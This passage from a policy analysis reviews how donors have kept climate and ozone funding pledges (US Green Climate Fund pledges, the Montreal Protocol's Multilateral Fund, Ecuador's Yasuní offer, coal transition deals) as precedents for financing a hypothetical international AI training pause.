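Late payment still did some harm, because the board can approve only what the trustee counts as available, so slow donors limited the size of the trial. The developing-country members said in 2025 that contributors' lack of transparency was "severely limiting" their ability to plan. Donors who mean to start small and expand later would normally say what results would persuade them to pay more. The fund's donors have not, and in July they rejected holding a pledging event in 2026.

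Money will soon limit what the fund can approve. Of the $474 million, the board had set aside $277.5 million before its July meeting and committed another $100 million there, which left $96.5 million. Palmuu's article puts the remainder at less than a million, but the article's own figures do not support this. If these sums do not already include the $21.6 million for Nepal, about $75 million remains. The payments that the World Bank expects by the end of 2027 would bring this to roughly $178 million before running costs, and another trial the size of the first would use all of it. The board's co-chairs warned in a paper that the fund might exhaust its capital by the end of 2027.

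The fund's rules call for a replenishment every four years, in which donors make new pledges. The first will start in 2027, and at the December 2026 meeting the co-chairs are due to present options for speeding it up. Even a generous round might come too late to avoid a funding gap. Donors had paid about 57 percent of their Dubai pledges after 26 months. If they pledged again in late 2027 and paid at the same pace, a little over half of the new money would have arrived by early 2030.

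## United States pledges to the Green Climate Fund

The United States has promised the Green Climate Fund more money than any other donor has, and the presidency has changed party three times since the first promise. The fund, based in South Korea, provides grants, cheap loans, guarantees and equity to projects that cut emissions or help developing countries cope with climate change. Its board has 24 members, half from developed countries and half from developing ones, and by the end of 2025 it had approved $19.3 billion for 336 projects.

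### From the first pledge to the withdrawal

| Date | What happened | Paid so far | Promised but unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2014 | The Obama administration pledges $3 billion over four years | $0 | $3 billion |
| 8 March 2016 | It pays $500 million | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 17 January 2017 | It pays another $500 million, three days before leaving office | $1 billion | $2 billion |
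| 16 March 2017 | The Trump administration's first budget outline ends payments | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| April 2023 | The Biden administration pays $1 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| 2 December 2023 | Vice President Kamala Harris pledges another $3 billion, for 2024 to 2027 | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| 27 January 2025 | The second Trump administration cancels everything unpaid | $2 billion | $0 |
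| 8 January 2026 | It withdraws from the fund and gives up its board seat | $2 billion | $0 |

The dates up to 2017 come from *The Green Climate Fund (GCF)* (2019) and *International Climate Change Assistance* (2019), both by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. The payments match the fund's own records.

The first pledge was loosely worded. In *United States Support for Global Efforts to Combat Carbon Pollution*, the White House said that the government "intends to contribute" $3 billion, capped at 30 percent of what all donors confirmed. It also reserved the right to send part of the money to other climate funds.

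The first Trump administration stopped paying but did not cancel the pledge. The Green Climate Fund's *Status of Pledges and Contributions (Initial Resource Mobilization)* still listed $1 billion of the 2014 pledge as outstanding in August 2023. So the Biden administration could resume payments after six years without making a new pledge.

Within a week of the second Trump administration taking office, Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote to the UN secretary-general that the United States "rescinds any outstanding pledges" to the fund, as Mathiesen (2025) reported in *Trump rescinds $4B in US pledges for UN climate fund*. No donor had rescinded a pledge to the fund before, according to Mersie (2025) in *Trump reneges on $4B in Green Climate Fund financing*.

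The United States nevertheless kept its board seat for almost another year, giving it up in January 2026, the day after President Trump ordered a withdrawal from the UN climate convention. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent grouped the fund with "radical organizations" in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Announces the United States’ Immediate Withdrawal from the Green Climate Fund* (2026). Only members of the convention can sit on the board, so the United States would have to rejoin the convention before it could regain the seat.

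The fund removed the cancelled pledges from its tracker, though it still lists Peru's unpaid $6 million. The Green Climate Fund's *Status of Pledges and Contributions (Initial Resource Mobilization)* (2026) shows that the United States paid $2 billion of a $2 billion pledge in the first round and lists no American pledge in the current one. Anyone who calculated payment rates from this version alone would conclude that the United States had paid everything it pledged.

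### Why one president could not bind the next

A president can announce a pledge alone, but the government can spend the money only if Congress appropriates it by law. The 1992 climate convention, which the United States ratified with the Senate's consent, requires richer members to provide money, but neither it nor any other treaty set an amount.

The spending law for 2016 neither gave money to the fund nor prohibited payments to it. The Obama administration therefore paid out of the Economic Support Fund, a State Department account that the president may use to promote economic or political stability abroad, "on such terms and conditions as he may determine". The Biden administration used the same account for its $1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. International Climate Finance* (2023). So all $2 billion came from money that Congress had approved for general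 purposes. This allowed both administrations to pay without Congress setting money aside for the fund, but it also left the next president free to spend the account on something else.

The spending law for 2023 specified no sum for the Green Climate Fund, even though President Biden's party controlled both houses of Congress when the law passed. For 2024 his administration asked for $1.6 billion. That year's law had no line for the fund, though it gave $125 million to the Clean Technology Fund, which the World Bank runs.

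The administration changed its approach for 2025, requesting no ordinary appropriation for the fund and instead proposing $3 billion over four years as mandatory spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. International Climate Finance* (2024). Such spending doesn't depend on the yearly budget vote, but Congress has to pass a law to create it. Harris's pledge had been subject to the availability of funds, according to *US pledges $3 bln for green climate fund at COP28*, a Reuters report in The Business Standard. The Biden administration left office 13 months after the pledge without having paid any of it.

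The United States came much closer to meeting a larger pledge that depended less on Congress. Biden had promised $11.4 billion a year in climate finance of all kinds by 2024, and his administration estimated that the 2023 total would exceed $9.5 billion. Congress had set aside only about $1 billion specifically for climate finance that year, but agencies could also count parts of their other aid budgets. The administration's definition also covered export credits, development loans and private investment, which were all easier to get than grants.

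The United States did much better on an older pledge. In 2008 the Republican Bush administration promised $2 billion to the Climate Investment Funds, a pair of World Bank funds that includes the Clean Technology Fund. The Congressional Research Service's yearly figures for what Congress approved for the funds between 2010 and 2016 add up to $2.0 billion. President Obama, a Democrat, carried out the pledge, and Republicans controlled the House of Representatives for most of that time.

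This shows that the United States can meet a pledge even when the money needs yearly votes. The money for the older pledge went through the Treasury's regular budget to funds at the World Bank, and the total was spread over seven years. The Green Climate Fund was more closely tied to the UN, which the Trump administration cited when it stopped paying. However, the older pledge passed from one president who supported it to another who did, and Congress had approved all the money before a hostile president took office.

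### Donors that signed and paid

Most large donors turn a pledge into a signed contribution agreement. Germany said in December 2018 that it would double its contribution to €1.5 billion, and signed an agreement a year later, according to the Green Climate Fund's *Contribution Agreement with Germany (GCF-1)* (2019). Olaf Scholz replaced Angela Merkel as chancellor in December 2021, and by August 2023 the fund had received the full amount. The change of government was a fairly gentle test of Germany's commitment, because the Social Democrats belonged to both governments.

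Sweden had a sharper change in 2022, when a right-wing government replaced a centre-left one. The new government pledged 8 billion kronor, the same as its predecessor had in 2019, and signed in December 2024. By the end of 2025 it had paid in full, counting promissory notes.

The United States signed an arrangement too, in March 2016, and amended it in January 2017. It made its first two payments in those same months. Its signed total has never exceeded what it paid. It apparently signed only for money it already had, so the rest of its pledge never became a signed commitment.

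Signed pledges still carry political risk. The agreements of Norway, Denmark, Finland and Canada are subject to parliamentary approval, and Britain halved a signed pledge in May 2026. But in a parliamentary system, the government that signs can usually get its budget passed. An American president may face a Congress controlled by the other party, and even one controlled by the president's own party may have other priorities, as the 2023 law shows.

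The next table covers the eight donors that have pledged the most since 2014. Amounts are in billions of dollars at the fund's fixed exchange rates, and "paid" includes promissory notes. The American row includes the cancelled pledges. The last column leaves out the current funding round, which runs to the end of 2027, because most donors still have time to pay.

| Donor | Pledged in all rounds | Paid by July 2026 | Share paid | Share paid, rounds before 2024 |
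|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6.00 | 2.00 | 33 percent | 67 percent |
| Britain | 5.06 | 3.87 | 76 percent | 100 percent |
| Germany | 4.85 | 3.77 | 78 percent | 100 percent |
| France | 4.52 | 3.54 | 78 percent | 100 percent |
| Japan | 4.22 | 3.61 | 86 percent | 100 percent |
| Sweden | 2.20 | 2.20 | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Italy | 1.00 | 0.65 | 65 percent | 97 percent |
| Norway | 1.00 | 0.92 | 92 percent | 100 percent |

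The United States pledged the most but has paid less than Sweden, which has about 10 million people. The other seven countries have paid 81 percent of what they pledged. In the two completed rounds, they paid nearly everything they had pledged, a much better record than one would expect from the arguments over the $100 billion goal. These pledges were specific sums that individual governments had signed for.

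The American figure of 67 percent slightly overstates how well the United States kept its pledge, since only half of the money it delivered arrived within the promised four years. The British figure will probably end near 80 percent. The tracker still shows Britain's full pledge for the current round, but if Britain pays only half of that pledge, it will have delivered about $4.1 billion of $5.1 billion.

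### Whether others filled the gap

After the first American halt, the fund held its next pledging conference in Paris in October 2019, without the United States. Britain, Germany, France, Norway and Sweden at least doubled their pledges in their own currencies, and South Korea did so in dollars. Japan and Canada did not increase theirs, and Australia gave nothing. Total pledges from donors other than the United States rose 35 percent, from $7.3 billion in the first round to $9.9 billion. The increase exceeded the $2 billion the United States then owed, but it would not also have covered a new American pledge.

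The fund still ran short of money in 2022. It can approve projects only if cash, promissory notes or signed pledges cover them, so approvals fell from $2.9 billion in 2021 to $1.42 billion. Climate Funds Update (2026) links the shortage to when donors were due to pay. Another $2 billion from the United States would have eased it.

Nobody has filled the second gap. Pledges for the current round fell from $12.8 billion in July 2024 to $10.6 billion in March 2025, after the United States cancelled its $3 billion pledge. The drop was less than $3 billion because Sweden had pledged in the meantime. The total was still $10.6 billion in July 2026. Subtracting Britain's cut leaves about $9.5 billion, less than the previous round even before adjusting for inflation.

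Climate Funds Update concludes that other countries' new and increased contributions "cannot make up for the US shortfall". The fund's management had aimed to raise $17 billion in the next round but left that goal out of its latest work programme. The round began in mid-2026 and will probably lead to a pledging conference in late 2027.

After the American withdrawal, the Green Climate Fund (2026) said that it had full funding for every project it had approved, and it had just approved a record $3.26 billion in one year. The fund had never counted the unsigned American money when deciding how much it could approve. This limited what it could approve while the pledge stood, but it also meant that the cancellation did not force the fund to break any promise to a developing country.

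### The same country as party and payer

The United States would be harder to do without in an AI pause than in the Green Climate Fund. It has roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 15 percent for China and about 5 percent for the European Union, according to *AI race needs a brake pedal*, a Korea Times opinion piece by Nicolas Miailhe of the diplomacy group AI Safety Connect. The piece gives no source for these figures, but a pause without the United States would make little sense even if its share were much lower. Other countries would also expect the United States to pay, since it is rich and its government would be one of the two asking them to stop.

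If the United States stopped paying into an AI pause fund, the increase needed from other donors would depend on how the fund divided contributions. If the US share had been 30 percent, the limit the United States set for itself in 2014, the others would have to raise their contributions by 43 percent to replace it. They raised their contributions to the Green Climate Fund by 35 percent in 2019, so this would be difficult but perhaps not hopeless. If each country had paid in proportion to its computing capacity, the others would have to quadruple their contributions. Climate donors have never responded with an increase close to that size.

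American companies would also compete for the money. If the US government seized their chips, they could sue for compensation, but a foreign government could not sue over an unpaid American pledge. Congress would therefore probably pay the companies first.

A change of president could endanger both the pause and the payments. The Trump administration cancelled US pledges to the Green Climate Fund as part of leaving the Paris Agreement, and a president who rejected an AI pause would have little reason to keep paying for it. Countries that had closed chip plants would then lose both the plants and the compensation, while American companies resumed training AI models. A president could also keep the pause but let the payments lapse, because a treaty or law limiting training can stay in force without a yearly vote.

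The Green Climate Fund kept the $2 billion it had received, including the $500 million that the Obama administration paid three days before leaving office. A government that agreed to close a chip plant in return for American money would have good reason to ask that Congress appropriate the full amount, and that a fund hold it, before the plant closed.

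## Funds that paid countries to give something up

Three climate and ozone funding efforts are tests of whether rich states will pay countries to give something up, as an AI pause fund would. Since 1991 the Multilateral Fund has paid developing countries to stop making and using chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Ecuador asked for $3.6 billion to leave an oil field untouched and collected about $13 million. Since 2021 rich states have promised South Africa, Indonesia and Vietnam $44 billion, mostly in loans and private investment, to move away from coal.

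### The bargain over ozone

CFCs, once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rich countries agreed to cut CFCs and gave developing countries ten more years to do the same. China and India stayed out because they had done little of the damage, they expected millions of households to buy their first refrigerators, and the substitutes cost more.

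Governments brought China and India into the Montreal Protocol by agreeing to pay. In London in 1990, they created the Multilateral Fund with a three-year budget of $160 million, which would rise by $80 million if the two countries joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The treaty is much firmer than anything in climate finance. Under Article 10, the Fund must meet "all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries' compliance, and contributions must be additional to other aid. Under Article 5, those countries' ability to comply depends on the money. A country that considers the funding inadequate can notify the treaty's secretariat, and the other parties then cannot start proceedings against it until they have met to consider the complaint. No climate fund gives recipients that much leverage. The same clause in an AI pause would be risky because it would give an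 unpaid country a legal excuse to resume training.

Rich states also tried to avoid setting precedents. The United States opposed a new fund until a few weeks before the London meeting, partly because it feared a precedent for climate change. Article 10 therefore ends by stating that the arrangement is "without prejudice" to future arrangements on other environmental issues. Donors to the loss and damage fund had the same worry 36 years later, when the EU's board member insisted that helping Nepal set no precedent.

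Under the bargain, countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. Money was one reason. Another was that members banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty.

### What counts as an agreed incremental cost

An incremental cost is the extra cost a country bears because it obeys the treaty. For a factory that switches chemicals, it is roughly:

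incremental cost = new equipment + extra running costs for a limited period − savings from the switch

"Agreed" means that the Fund's Executive Committee has accepted the cost. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on the committee, so neither side can set the price alone. The promise is tolerable to donors because they owe only what the committee has approved.

The committee's rules for HFCs are an example. HFCs replaced the older chemicals in cooling equipment. They do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed to cut them too in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025) sets out funding ceilings in dollars per kilogram of HFC that a factory uses. The ceiling for a maker of household refrigerators is $13.76, of which running costs can make up $5.75. For polyurethane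 foam, the figures are $9.00 and $5.20.

Suppose a refrigerator factory uses 100 tonnes of HFCs a year, and switching would require $900,000 of new equipment and $700,000 of extra running costs, or $1.6 million in total. The committee would count only $575,000 of the running costs, which would reduce the claim to $1,475,000. The overall ceiling would then reduce it to $1,376,000. The factory would receive 86 percent of its costs and cover the other $224,000 itself. Ceilings for smaller firms are 32 percent higher in refrigeration and air conditioning and 40 percent higher in foam.

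Countries that use very few HFCs skip the calculation. Each gets a lump sum of between $135,000 and $360,000 for the first 10 percent cut, and must promise to make that cut without asking for more money.

The rules for factories that make the chemicals are closer to what an AI pause fund would need. The committee can pay for profits lost when a plant closes or produces less, compensation for displaced workers, and dismantling the plant. Rich states would not accept the word "compensation" in the loss and damage fund but accept it here, probably because the sums are capped and nobody has to admit fault. However, the committee has not set the amounts, and it will consider compensation for HFC producers case by case once their countries have officially reported what they produce.

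A cut-off date stops countries from building factories in order to be paid to convert them. Factory capacity qualifies for payment only if it existed before 1 January 2020, or 1 January 2024 for a group of countries on a later timetable. An AI pause fund would need a similar date for data centres and chip plants. Negotiators would have to set it early, because a long negotiation without a date would encourage building.

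The Fund also sometimes pays the same factory twice. Some factories replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which deplete ozone less, then switched to HFCs with the Fund's help, and now have to give those up as well. The committee decided that they qualify for money again. This is fair to owners who did what governments asked, but the cost of a ban can then grow each time governments widen it. If governments lowered the computing threshold of an AI pause after a few years, the countries affected would have a similar claim.

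Governments asked for the HFC guidelines within two years of the 2016 amendment. The committee began discussing them in 2017 and reached agreement in December 2024, about six years late. It still had to settle the baseline for measuring each country's reductions, and did part of that in May 2025. The fund had 25 years' experience of pricing chemical conversions, so a new fund that had to price abandoned AI projects would be unlikely to go faster.

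Paying countries to give something up also requires checking that they have done so, and the Fund's record on this is mixed. It pays in tranches, and countries must report how they used one before they get the next. But in 2018 scientists measuring the air found that emissions of CFC-11 were rising again, although every country was supposed to have stopped producing it. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, although China had taken the Fund's money to end CFC production. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. Measured emissions of HFC-23, an industrial by-product that the Fund now pays factories to control, also exceed what countries report. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, governments encouraged each other to share HFC-23 data voluntarily, which is a weak response to the gap.

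### Fixed shares and three-year budgets

The treaty requires developed countries to share the Fund's budget according to the UN scale of assessments, the formula for dividing the UN's costs, which depends mainly on national income. No country pays more than 22 percent, a limit that affects only the United States. A country can deliver up to a fifth of its share as direct projects in developing countries.

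Governments set a new budget every three years. A panel of technical experts first estimates what developing countries will need to comply, and governments then negotiate the total. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/6*, governments ordered the study for the 2027–2029 budget a year before the negotiation. For that round, the panel also built a calculation tool so that negotiators could see how each assumption changed the total. According to the Ozone Secretariat, this was meant to make the process more transparent.

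The amounts below are the budgets that the Multilateral Fund lists for each period, with the 2027–2029 figure from the Ozone Secretariat.

| Period | Budget, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | 160 |
| 1994–1996 | 510 |
| 1997–1999 | 540 |
| 2000–2002 | 475.7 |
| 2003–2005 | 573 |
| 2006–2008 | 470 |
| 2009–2011 | 490 |
| 2012–2014 | 450 |
| 2015–2017 | 507.5 |
| 2018–2020 | 540 |
| 2021–2023 | 540 |
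| 2024–2026 | 965 |
| 2027–2029 | 695 |

The Fund's budget stayed between $450 million and $573 million in each of the ten rounds from 1994 to 2023, under presidents and governments of many kinds. Prices in the United States roughly doubled over that period, so the budget shrank by about half in real terms.

The Fund's budgets up to 2026 total $6.2 billion. Donors have contributed less than that, because the budgets count money left over from one period again in the next. By 2020 donors had paid in roughly $4 billion, against budgets of $4.7 billion. Over the Fund's life they have paid well over 90 percent of what they owed, and Russia and other former Soviet states owe much of the old debt. The Fund's treasurer tells each committee meeting what every country has paid, so a country that underpays can be identified, whereas the collective total under the $100 billion goal could conceal its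 shortfall.

The latest round went less well. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported from the Kigali talks that the expert panel put the need for 2027–2029 at between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, and noted concern about financial pressures on governments. Governments settled on $695 million, or 41 to 57 percent of the estimated need. Only $360 million of it is new money, and the other $335 million is left over from earlier. In the 2021–2023 round, which the pandemic delayed until July 2022, donors had agreed to $475 million in new contributions, according to IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks* (2022). New money has therefore fallen by 24 percent since that round.

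Donors argued that the Fund had not spent the money it already had. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, also criticised the underspending in its *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025), but because it saw the unspent budget as "missed opportunities". The committee normally meets twice a year. Over two meetings, in December 2024 and May 2025, it approved $153 million for 369 projects, including the agencies' fees, while the budget allowed more than $320 million a year. At that rate of approval, $695 million would last four and a half years.

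But the pace was slow partly because the committee took so long to agree the HFC rules. It has now approved first-stage HFC plans in 91 countries for $174.5 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), and later stages will presumably cost more per country. If spending approaches the experts' forecast, the 2027–2029 budget will be too small. Even so, the plans seem to be having some effect. The same briefing reports that HFC production and use in developing countries began to fall in 2023.

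A fixed scale sets what fraction of the total each donor owes, so no country can quietly pay less than its share. Donors agree on the total every three years, and they can still choose a smaller one. For 2027–2029, a 22 percent share of the new money comes to about $79 million, or $26 million a year.

It is unclear how much of what it owed for 2025 and 2026 the United States has paid. Congress must approve the money each year, as it does for voluntary pledges, so an assessed contribution does not protect the Fund from a hostile administration. E&E News' *5 things to know about Trump’s attacks on the Montreal Protocol* called an American withdrawal unlikely, in part because it could hurt American businesses, but warned that cuts to international funding could hobble the treaty. When President Trump ordered the United States out of the UN climate convention in January 2026, he kept it in the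 ozone treaty.

### Why paying suited the United States

The standard explanation for this record is that the payers were acting in their own interest. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues this in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), and the economist Scott Barrett makes a closely related argument in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). Both rely on 1988 estimates by the US Environmental Protection Agency. The figures are in billions of 1985 dollars and cover only the United States.

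| | Other countries join the treaty | The United States cuts CFCs alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefit | 3,554 | 1,352 |

Most of the benefit is the value of preventing American deaths from skin cancer over more than a century. The cost is the same in both columns because American companies make the same cuts either way. On these figures, the United States should have acted even if no other country did. The difference between the columns, about $2.2 trillion, is what other countries' cuts were worth to Americans.

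The Fund was very cheap by comparison. If the United States had paid a quarter of every budget since 1991, it would have spent about $1.6 billion. Only part of the $2.2 trillion came from developing countries joining, since Europe and Japan would have joined without payment. But paying would still have been worthwhile even if the estimate were a hundred times too high.

Barrett focuses more on how the treaty kept countries in. The trade ban made staying out expensive, and the Fund kept the cost of joining low for poor countries. In his view the two worked together, because threatening poor countries with lost trade would have looked like bullying if rich countries had not also offered to cover their costs.

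Sunstein contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that the United States never ratified. He uses estimates that it would have cost Americans $325 billion and brought them $12 billion in benefits. He concludes that American governments behaved consistently, supporting the treaty that benefited the country on net and rejecting Kyoto, which did not.

The estimated benefits depend on the dollar value that the agency put on a life and on forecasts of CFC use far into the future, though they would exceed the costs even if they were 90 percent lower. A more interesting problem with the account is that the United States resisted the Fund in 1990, when the bill was tiny and the benefits, on its own figures, were enormous. Officials were most likely worried about setting a precedent for the next treaty, since paying poor countries over climate change could have cost far more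 than the Fund. If so, self-interest explains why the United States eventually paid, but it was not enough to make the country pay readily.

American chemical companies had their own reasons, since they had invested in substitutes and gained customers when other countries banned the old products. Industry still makes this argument. Kevin Fay, who runs an industry coalition called the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, told E&E News that international support helps promote American "technology and U.S. industry and jobs". Payments for an oil field or a chip plant to simply stop producing have no similar industry support.

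Everyone benefited from the ozone phase-out, but fair-skinned people benefited most because they are most at risk of skin cancer, and many of them live in the countries that paid. The Fund's newer work on HFCs protects the climate instead. Full implementation of the Kigali Amendment could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, but that benefit is spread across the whole world, so the countries that pay get only a share of it. This difference might help explain the weak result in Kigali in 2026. It is probably not the whole explanation, because donors approved a record $965 million for 2024–2026 after the Fund had already taken on HFCs.

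### Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground

In 2007 President Rafael Correa of Ecuador offered not to drill the Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini (ITT) oil fields. They lie under Yasuní National Park, a part of the Amazon with exceptional wildlife where Indigenous groups live in voluntary isolation. The fields held about 846 million barrels, roughly a fifth of the country's reserves. Ecuador valued the income it would give up at $7.2 billion and asked other countries for half, $3.6 billion over 13 years.

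In August 2010 Ecuador and the UN Development Programme set up a trust fund to hold the money and spend it on renewable energy and similar projects. Contributors would get certificates that entitled them to a refund if Ecuador drilled. The government estimated that leaving the oil in the ground would avoid 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Contributors would therefore pay about $9 a tonne, a reasonable price at the time, assuming that other producers did not pump more oil instead.

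On 15 August 2013 Correa ended the plan on television and said that the world had failed Ecuador. The trust fund had received $13.3 million, or 0.37 percent of the target. Pledges of all kinds totaled about $116 million, including Italian debt relief and German park aid that was never going to pass through the trust fund.

Donors gave several reasons for holding back. Germany mattered most, because its parliament had backed the idea in 2008 and other governments were watching it. Dirk Niebel, who became development minister in 2009, refused to pay. He objected to rewarding a country for not doing something and feared that other oil producers would ask for the same. This argument about precedent was stronger than it had been in 1990, because there are far more oil deposits than CFC factories and no treaty limited who could claim.

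Others doubted that Ecuador would keep its side of the agreement. The refund certificates depended on the government honouring them, and Ecuador had defaulted on foreign bonds in 2008. Correa damaged the plan in January 2010, when he publicly attacked the terms his own negotiators had agreed for the trust fund, and his foreign minister resigned. His government also kept a plan for drilling ready throughout. This was arguably a bargaining tactic, but it made Ecuador's promise never to drill harder to believe.

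The government also raised its estimate of the oil's value to about $18 billion by 2013, two and a half times the original figure, which gave it less reason to accept $3.6 billion. Countries in an AI pause would be similarly tempted to quit if the expected profits from advanced AI grew and the payments did not.

The benefits of leaving the oil in the ground would have gone mainly to the people and wildlife of Yasuní. The payers would have shared a small climate benefit, since the 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide avoided equalled four or five days of the world's emissions at the time. A German minister could not have presented the payments to voters as protection for Germans, in the way that an American president could present ozone protection as preventing skin cancer among Americans.

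Drilling began in 2016. In a referendum on 20 August 2023, about 59 percent of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop it, although the state oil company had warned that this would cost the country nearly $14 billion over two decades. The courts gave the government a year to withdraw. It closed a first well in August 2024 and said that it needed until 2029 to finish. Ecuadorians had therefore voted to give up the remaining oil without being paid for it. Donors could conclude that they were right not to pay, because a country might stop anyway for its own reasons. But by the time of the vote, the forest had been exposed to roads, wells and pipelines for seven years, and the government has found the decision hard to carry out because it needs the money.

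### The coal deals

Rich states tried a different approach with coal, the Just Energy Transition Partnership. This is a political agreement in which a group of donors promises money and a coal-dependent country promises to move faster to cleaner power. "Just" refers to help for the workers and towns that lose their income. The donors include the EU, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and, until 2025, the United States, though not every donor joins every deal.

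| Country | Announced | Headline sum | Grants, as a share of the public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | November 2021 | $8.5 billion | about 4 percent |
| Indonesia | November 2022 | $20 billion, half of it private | under 3 percent |
| Vietnam | December 2022 | $15.5 billion, half of it private | about 4 percent |

South Africa's 2022 investment plan gives the clearest breakdown. Of the $8.5 billion, about $5.3 billion was concessional loans, $1.5 billion commercial loans, $1.3 billion guarantees and $330 million grants. The plan's estimate for the whole transition was about $98 billion over five years, so the $8.5 billion covered 9 percent of the cost and the grants a third of 1 percent.

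Most of the money was meant for wind farms and power lines, and little of it could compensate anyone for giving up coal. South Africa has about 90,000 coal miners, so a grant of $330 million would come to less than $3,700 each, even if all of it went to them.

South Africa's state power company, Eskom, closed the old Komati coal station in October 2022. The World Bank provided $497 million, nearly all of it as loans, to convert the site to renewable energy and help the workers. South Africa's climate commission later found that officials had prepared the workers and the town badly. Komati became an argument against further closures, and the country was also short of electricity, so the government let Eskom run three other old stations until 2030, years longer than planned.

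Indonesia has had similar trouble. Its best-known project was to close Cirebon-1, a privately owned coal plant in Java, about seven years early, with help from the Asian Development Bank. The owners would have lost years of guaranteed contract income. In late 2025 Indonesian officials said they were dropping the plan. The partnership could fund new plants that would earn a return, but nobody wanted to pay the full cost of closing a modern one.

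Little of the money has arrived. In 2025, Indonesian officials could identify a little over $1 billion in funding out of the $20 billion announced, and Vietnam had received hardly anything. South Africa did better because France and Germany made large loans to its government early on. These figures are at least a year old and often combine approved money with money paid out, so the amounts each country had received by late 2026 might be higher or lower.

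The United States left all three partnerships in March 2025. South Africa lost $56 million in grants and about $1 billion in possible commercial investment, but total pledges there fell only from $13.8 billion to $12.8 billion, because other countries had joined or increased their offers since 2021. In Indonesia, Germany replaced the United States as co-leader of the donors with Japan. The partnerships survived mainly because grants made up so little of the American share. Losing the $56 million still mattered more than its size suggests, because grants were the scarcest part of the deal and paid for training and planning.

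People who live near coal plants gain most from closing them, because they breathe cleaner air. The payers get a share of the climate benefit, interest on their loans and sometimes contracts for their companies. Lenders can therefore roughly break even while the recipient takes on the debt, which makes the coal deals much easier to offer than the ozone bargain. They are also easier for a recipient to abandon. No treaty requires South Africa to close its coal stations, and it faces no trade ban if it keeps them open, so it delayed closing them when closure became unpopular.

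## The size of an AI pause fund set against the climate record

The table sets the cases side by side. "Delivered" means provided and mobilised for the $100 billion goal and money received for the funds.

| Case | Promised | Due | Delivered on time | Delivered to date | Grant share | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion goal | $100 billion a year | 2020 | $83.3 billion | $136.7 billion in 2024 | 26 percent of public money in 2020, 29 percent in 2024 | Voluntary, joint |
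| $300 billion goal | $300 billion a year | 2035 | Not yet due | Not yet due | No minimum | Voluntary, joint |
| Loss and damage fund | $822 million | No date | No date | $474 million, none of it passed on | All of the first $342 million | Voluntary |
| Green Climate Fund, 2020–2023 round | $9.87 billion | 2023 | No separate figure | $9.85 billion | 96 percent | Voluntary, then signed |
| US pledges to the Green Climate Fund | $6 billion | Half by 2018, half by 2027 | $1 billion by 2018 | $2 billion, the rest cancelled | All | Voluntary |
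| Multilateral Fund (ozone) | $4.7 billion in budgets to 2020 | Every three years | No separate figure | Over 90 percent of what donors owed | Almost all | Fixed shares |
| Ecuador's oil field | $116 million, against $3.6 billion requested | Over 13 years | Plan ended early | About $13 million | Most | Voluntary |
| Coal deals | $44 billion | Three to five years after each deal | Little | About $1 billion of Indonesia's $20 billion | 3 to 4 percent of public money | Voluntary |

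Some of these figures are uncertain. The $100 billion row counts commitments, which exceed payments. For Ecuador, the UN Development Programme gave Climate Home News a lower figure of $10.2 million deposited in the trust fund. Most of the difference seems to be money that Ecuador held in a separate national fund.

The small pledges have the highest grant share. According to the Green Climate Fund's *Status of Pledges and Contributions* (2026), contributions to its 2020–2023 round were worth $9.45 billion as gifts, out of $9.87 billion pledged. That is about $2.5 billion a year, more than any other pooled fund in the table has collected. Climate grants of all kinds came to $29.7 billion in 2024, but they went through many separate agencies, banks and funds.

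### What a pause might cost the countries that lose

An estimate needs four numbers: how much AI adds to growth each year, how large the recipients' economies are, how long the pause has lasted, and how much of AI's contribution the pause removes. Only the size of the economies is reasonably well known. The estimate below is a range, not a forecast.

Economists disagree widely about how much AI will raise economic growth. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and elsewhere, reviews the dispute. The researchers think AI will almost certainly raise growth, but some of the economists they cite expect a modest effect and others think governments should plan for a very large one.

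The low figure comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which estimates that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percent a year. The high figure comes from the OECD's *Macroeconomic Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 Economies* (2025), which estimates that AI would add up to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker in countries well placed to use it, such as the United States and Britain.

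Both estimates are for rich economies. Dennis and colleagues report analyses in which AI benefits high-income countries more or sooner, partly because poorer countries have fewer computers and worse internet access. So 1.3 percent is probably too high for most recipients. The effect could still be larger, though, because Dennis and colleagues think much larger effects are possible if AI can replace human labour cheaply.

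The recipients fall into three groups, with rough figures for yearly output at market exchange rates:

- Low-income countries produce about $0.6 trillion.
- All developing countries except China produce about $22 trillion. This uses the World Bank's income line, which was $14,005 per person in 2023.
- Adding Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make the chips, the memory and the machines, brings the total to about $30 trillion.

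The United States and China would pay their own costs in this exercise. The third group could easily be larger. Germany, where one company makes the optics for the most advanced chip-making machines, would add almost $5 trillion.

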